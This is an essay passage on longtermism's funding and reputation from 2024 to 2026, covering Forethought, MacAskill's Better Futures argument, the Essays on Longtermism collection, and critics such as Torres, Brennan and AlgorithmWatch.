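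Good Ventures had likewise declined in 2024 to fund the research on digital minds that Open Philanthropy's staff wanted to support. In both cases the grantmakers kept their priorities, but the donor limited what they could fund. This changed who pays for longtermist research, but it doesn't show that Good Ventures rejected longtermism. The foundation may have disliked the topics or worried about being associated with MacAskill, whom many people connect with Bankman-Fried. Neel Nanda, who made Forethought a grant from a budget he controlled, wrote that Open Philanthropy couldn't fund it directly for reasons he didn't think "particularly important".

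Nanda is an unlikely funder of this work, because in 2022 he told effective altruists to drop the philosophy and talk about extinction. But he thought such high-level thinking had a fantastic track record, and he had found nothing better to spend his budget on. He also mentioned the prospect of money from Anthropic's employees. Forethought already accepts donations from people at companies trying to build AGI, and says it is watching how large a share they make up. If that share grows, Forethought, which also advises AI companies, will have the same conflict of interest that critics see in charities hoping for Anthropic money.

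Serhat, a commenter on Forethought's funding page, asked what would count as success and what finding would persuade the group that a major part of its agenda was wrong. The second question is fair, and it would have been equally fair to ask Bostrom in 2005. In Forethought's paper on explosive AI progress, the data are consistent with an explosion or with none. A key estimate of how much faster progress gets as research effort grows ranges from 0.8 to 2.4 for computer vision, and the threshold for an explosion lies inside that range.

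### The case for better futures

Forethought's most longtermist project is *Better Futures*, a series of essays published in August 2025. MacAskill wrote two of them with Fin Moorhouse. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill distinguishes two ways of helping the long-term future. "Surviving" means avoiding a catastrophe, such as extinction, that would leave the future with almost no value. "Flourishing" means making the future better if humanity survives.

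Let *S* be the probability of surviving this century, and let *F* be the value of the future if we survive, as a share of the best feasible future. The expected value of the future is then *S* × *F*. Eliminating every risk of catastrophe would add (1 − *S*) × *F*, and making the surviving future as good as possible would add *S* × (1 − *F*). MacAskill's views are close to *S* = 80% and *F* = 10%, which give gains of 2% and 72%.

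| Chance of surviving | Value of the future if we survive | Gain from perfect flourishing ÷ gain from certain survival |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 |

By his figures, raising *F* from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk of extinction. He adds that a world that only just escapes extinction is probably badly run, so the futures that safety work saves may be worse than average. He also thinks flourishing is more neglected than survival, since nearly everyone already has a reason to want to survive.

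The result depends heavily on *F*, which nobody knows how to measure. MacAskill puts it low because he suspects that an ordinary person's utopia, a society like ours without its worst faults, might be only a small improvement on today's world compared with the best achievable society. Someone who thinks such a utopia would be 80% as good as anything possible gets a ratio of exactly 1 with the same chance of survival. The table also compares two complete solutions that no one has, while a donor needs to know how much a million dollars would change *S* or *F*. MacAskill says the strongest argument against his view is his doubt about how much anyone can improve flourishing, and he claims only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority.

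He now addresses a wider audience than in 2022. Readers don't have to be consequentialists, who judge actions solely by their outcomes, and "long-term" needn't mean trillions of years. But the argument that flourishing is as important as survival works only if people who don't yet exist matter a great deal. Someone who counts only the living would lose everything in an extinction but has far less to gain from perfecting the centuries after their death.

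The Effective Altruism Forum devoted a week of April 2026 to the Better Futures series, as Tremlett (2026) announced in *Better Futures Highlight Week*. Tom Barnes had complained in 2023 that effective altruists had nearly disowned longtermism. By 2026 they were again arguing about the far future in public, though on their own site and mostly with one another.

### *Essays on Longtermism* and the 2025 debate

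The academic work also continued after the institute that produced much of it closed. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) collects 30 chapters by supporters and critics, and Oxford University Press made the book free to download. It includes Greaves and MacAskill's case for strong longtermism, Shulman and Thornley's argument that governments don't need it, and Charlotte Unruh's argument that there is no moral duty to make the future go best.

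The book is better evidence of support for the subject before 2025 than in 2025, because academic collections take years to put together. Greaves and MacAskill's chapter had been circulating as a working paper since at least 2021. By the time the book came out, two of its three editors were at Vanderbilt University.

The Forum held an essay competition about the collection, and contributors introduced their chapters to possible entrants in a *Summary thread* (2025). *Talking about longtermism isn't very important*, written in response to the competition, called the book "just fine" and saw no reason to hold a contest about it. It described most of the chapters as either reprinted classics or new work that was not novel, plausible and important all at once.

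The essay argues that AI safety doesn't need longtermism. It also argues that even committed longtermists should spend less time debating whether longtermism is true, because the useful disagreements are about facts. Amanda Askell, Anthropic's philosopher, and Sven Neth had written a chapter on why longtermists might end up behaving much like everybody else. The effects of an action may fade over time, or they may last but be impossible to predict. And since there are many plausible arguments for discounting the future and few for giving it extra weight, someone unsure about morality should perhaps discount it a little.

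The essay's author took the problem of prediction most seriously. Washing out, the worry that an action's effects fade over time, seemed less of a problem for anyone who can influence how transformative AI arrives, since that might have permanent effects. On discounting, the author argued that an individual longtermist should give the future full weight to raise the average, because nearly everyone else gives it too little. Asking whether longtermism is true in general can't settle any of these questions. The author would have preferred a book of essays on space governance, with arguments about what to do now and what could wait for wiser people.

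One commenter agreed that people can do excellent AI safety work without being longtermists, but thought the essay overlooked that, in their experience, longtermists are "the bulk of people" who try to think clearly about "how wild the future could be". The commenter thought a lot of AI safety work by others would have been more useful if they had pictured extreme scenarios in detail. Some non-longtermists around San Francisco did try, but the commenter felt that most of them didn't go on to do anything very thoughtful or altruistic. The commenter also believed that longtermist writing had influenced most of the leading technical researchers.

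This may be true, but the commenter had no figures, and the causation could run the other way, with people who enjoy thinking about superintelligence and galactic civilizations being more likely to take up longtermism. The commenter wasn't very confident and guessed that more writing about longtermism would only slightly increase the number of such people. The commenter thought a better competition would ask people to rewrite *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of rapid AI progress, from the point where they stopped believing it.

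If the commenter is right, though, a funder could stop supporting longtermist philosophy, keep all its AI safety grants and notice no loss for years. Eventually, too few people would be able to anticipate unfamiliar problems. Forethought was founded on much the same worry.

### Critics who kept the label

People outside the movement mostly went on treating AI safety as a branch of longtermism. Torres and Timnit Gebru gave the connection a name, "TESCREAL", an acronym for seven overlapping sets of ideas:

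- transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance human beings;
- extropianism, which hopes to settle space and create new kinds of mind;
- singularitarianism, the expectation that people will build a superhuman intelligence fairly soon;
- cosmism, which is close to extropianism;
- rationalism, the community around Eliezer Yudkowsky;
- effective altruism;
- longtermism.

Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a hostile but detailed account, explains that Torres sees the movements in the acronym as one dangerous ideology, a secular religion whose heaven is a technological paradise. In Torres's view, believers who expect trillions of happy descendants could justify neglecting or harming people today. If Torres is right, an organization that stops saying "longtermism" still holds the same ideology.

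The history gives Torres's argument some support. Bostrom and Yudkowsky did encounter these ideas on the Extropians' email list. In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute claimed to have helped give rise to existential risk, effective altruism, longtermism and AI alignment. The academic Kessler likewise describes longtermism as an ideology that combined Bostrom's philosophy with effective altruism and Silicon Valley discourse.

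Brennan thinks the acronym is useful for showing outsiders which assumptions these people share. Yudkowsky wants AI research stopped because he expects it to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths that AI could have prevented. Both assume that human minds aren't unique and that AI will determine the future. But Republicans and Democrats also share assumptions about voting and free speech, and nobody would predict a politician's policies from those. An effective altruist can accept the arguments about AI without wanting to live forever or settle space.

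Brennan also points out that people who have reorganized their lives around AI risk did so because they expect advanced AI soon. Hardly any did so for the sake of future digital minds, over a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster. In Brennan's view, Torres's real disagreement with them is about whether AI could cause human extinction within about 30 years.

That seems to me the crux, and no genealogy can settle it.

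Whether a forecast that AI could kill everyone by 2050 is right depends on how AI develops, not on who first funded the forecasters. The shared origins of AI safety and longtermism therefore don't show that today's arguments for AI safety depend on longtermism, though those origins do help explain which dangers first attracted money and researchers. But Brennan goes too far in writing that philosophy "doesn't really enter into it", since Thornley's comparison with malaria charities suggests that donors who ignore future people might rank AI safety lower.

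Müller and Spielkamp make that last point their main concern in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper that AlgorithmWatch published in September 2025. AlgorithmWatch campaigns for accountability in the use of AI and says it takes long-term risks seriously. But Müller and Spielkamp argue that longtermism and effective altruism draw attention and money away from discrimination, working conditions and the environmental cost of data centres. They cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety, two years after its team had stopped calling itself longtermist.

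Some critics equate longtermism with its strong version and object that it lets even a 1% chance of extinction outweigh everything else. But that chance should also alarm someone who counts only people alive today.

Their better objections have little to do with the far future. They complain that technologists treat superintelligence as inevitable when societies could choose not to build it. They point out that a probability like 1% comes from polling experts about something that has never happened, unlike the odds of a coin toss. And they hold that no sum of benefits elsewhere can justify violating someone's basic rights. These objections apply equally to Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case for people alive now, so an AI safety group can't answer them by giving up longtermism or changing its name.

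Müller and Spielkamp also argue that extinction is a convenient worry for AI companies because it doesn't threaten their profits. This argument is less persuasive because many people who fear extinction want governments to license or slow down AI development, which could cost the companies a great deal. The two camps share some concerns. Müller and Spielkamp think longtermists neglect how human rights abuses can erode democracy until a society can no longer handle a crisis, and a similar fear about power motivates Forethought's work on coups.

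The label was still in use a year later. On 17 September 2026, during the argument over slowing AI development, the American political site Talking Points Memo grouped effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism together as "ERL" in *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*. It called the popular versions of these ideas "absurd and nonsensical" and found it worrying that so many people who warn about AI believe them. One example was Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher whose Twitter thread had set off the latest alarm. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that he spent formative years among London's rationalists.

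Talking Points Memo wrote that rationalists often worry about extinctions centuries or even millions of years away. Scott Alexander had warned in 2022 that the name "longtermism" would make the urgent danger from AI sound remote, and it still had that effect four years later, long after most AI safety organizations had stopped using it. The site had no sympathy for the philosophy but did not dismiss the danger, writing that "we can't go from ERL is absurd to AI is fine."
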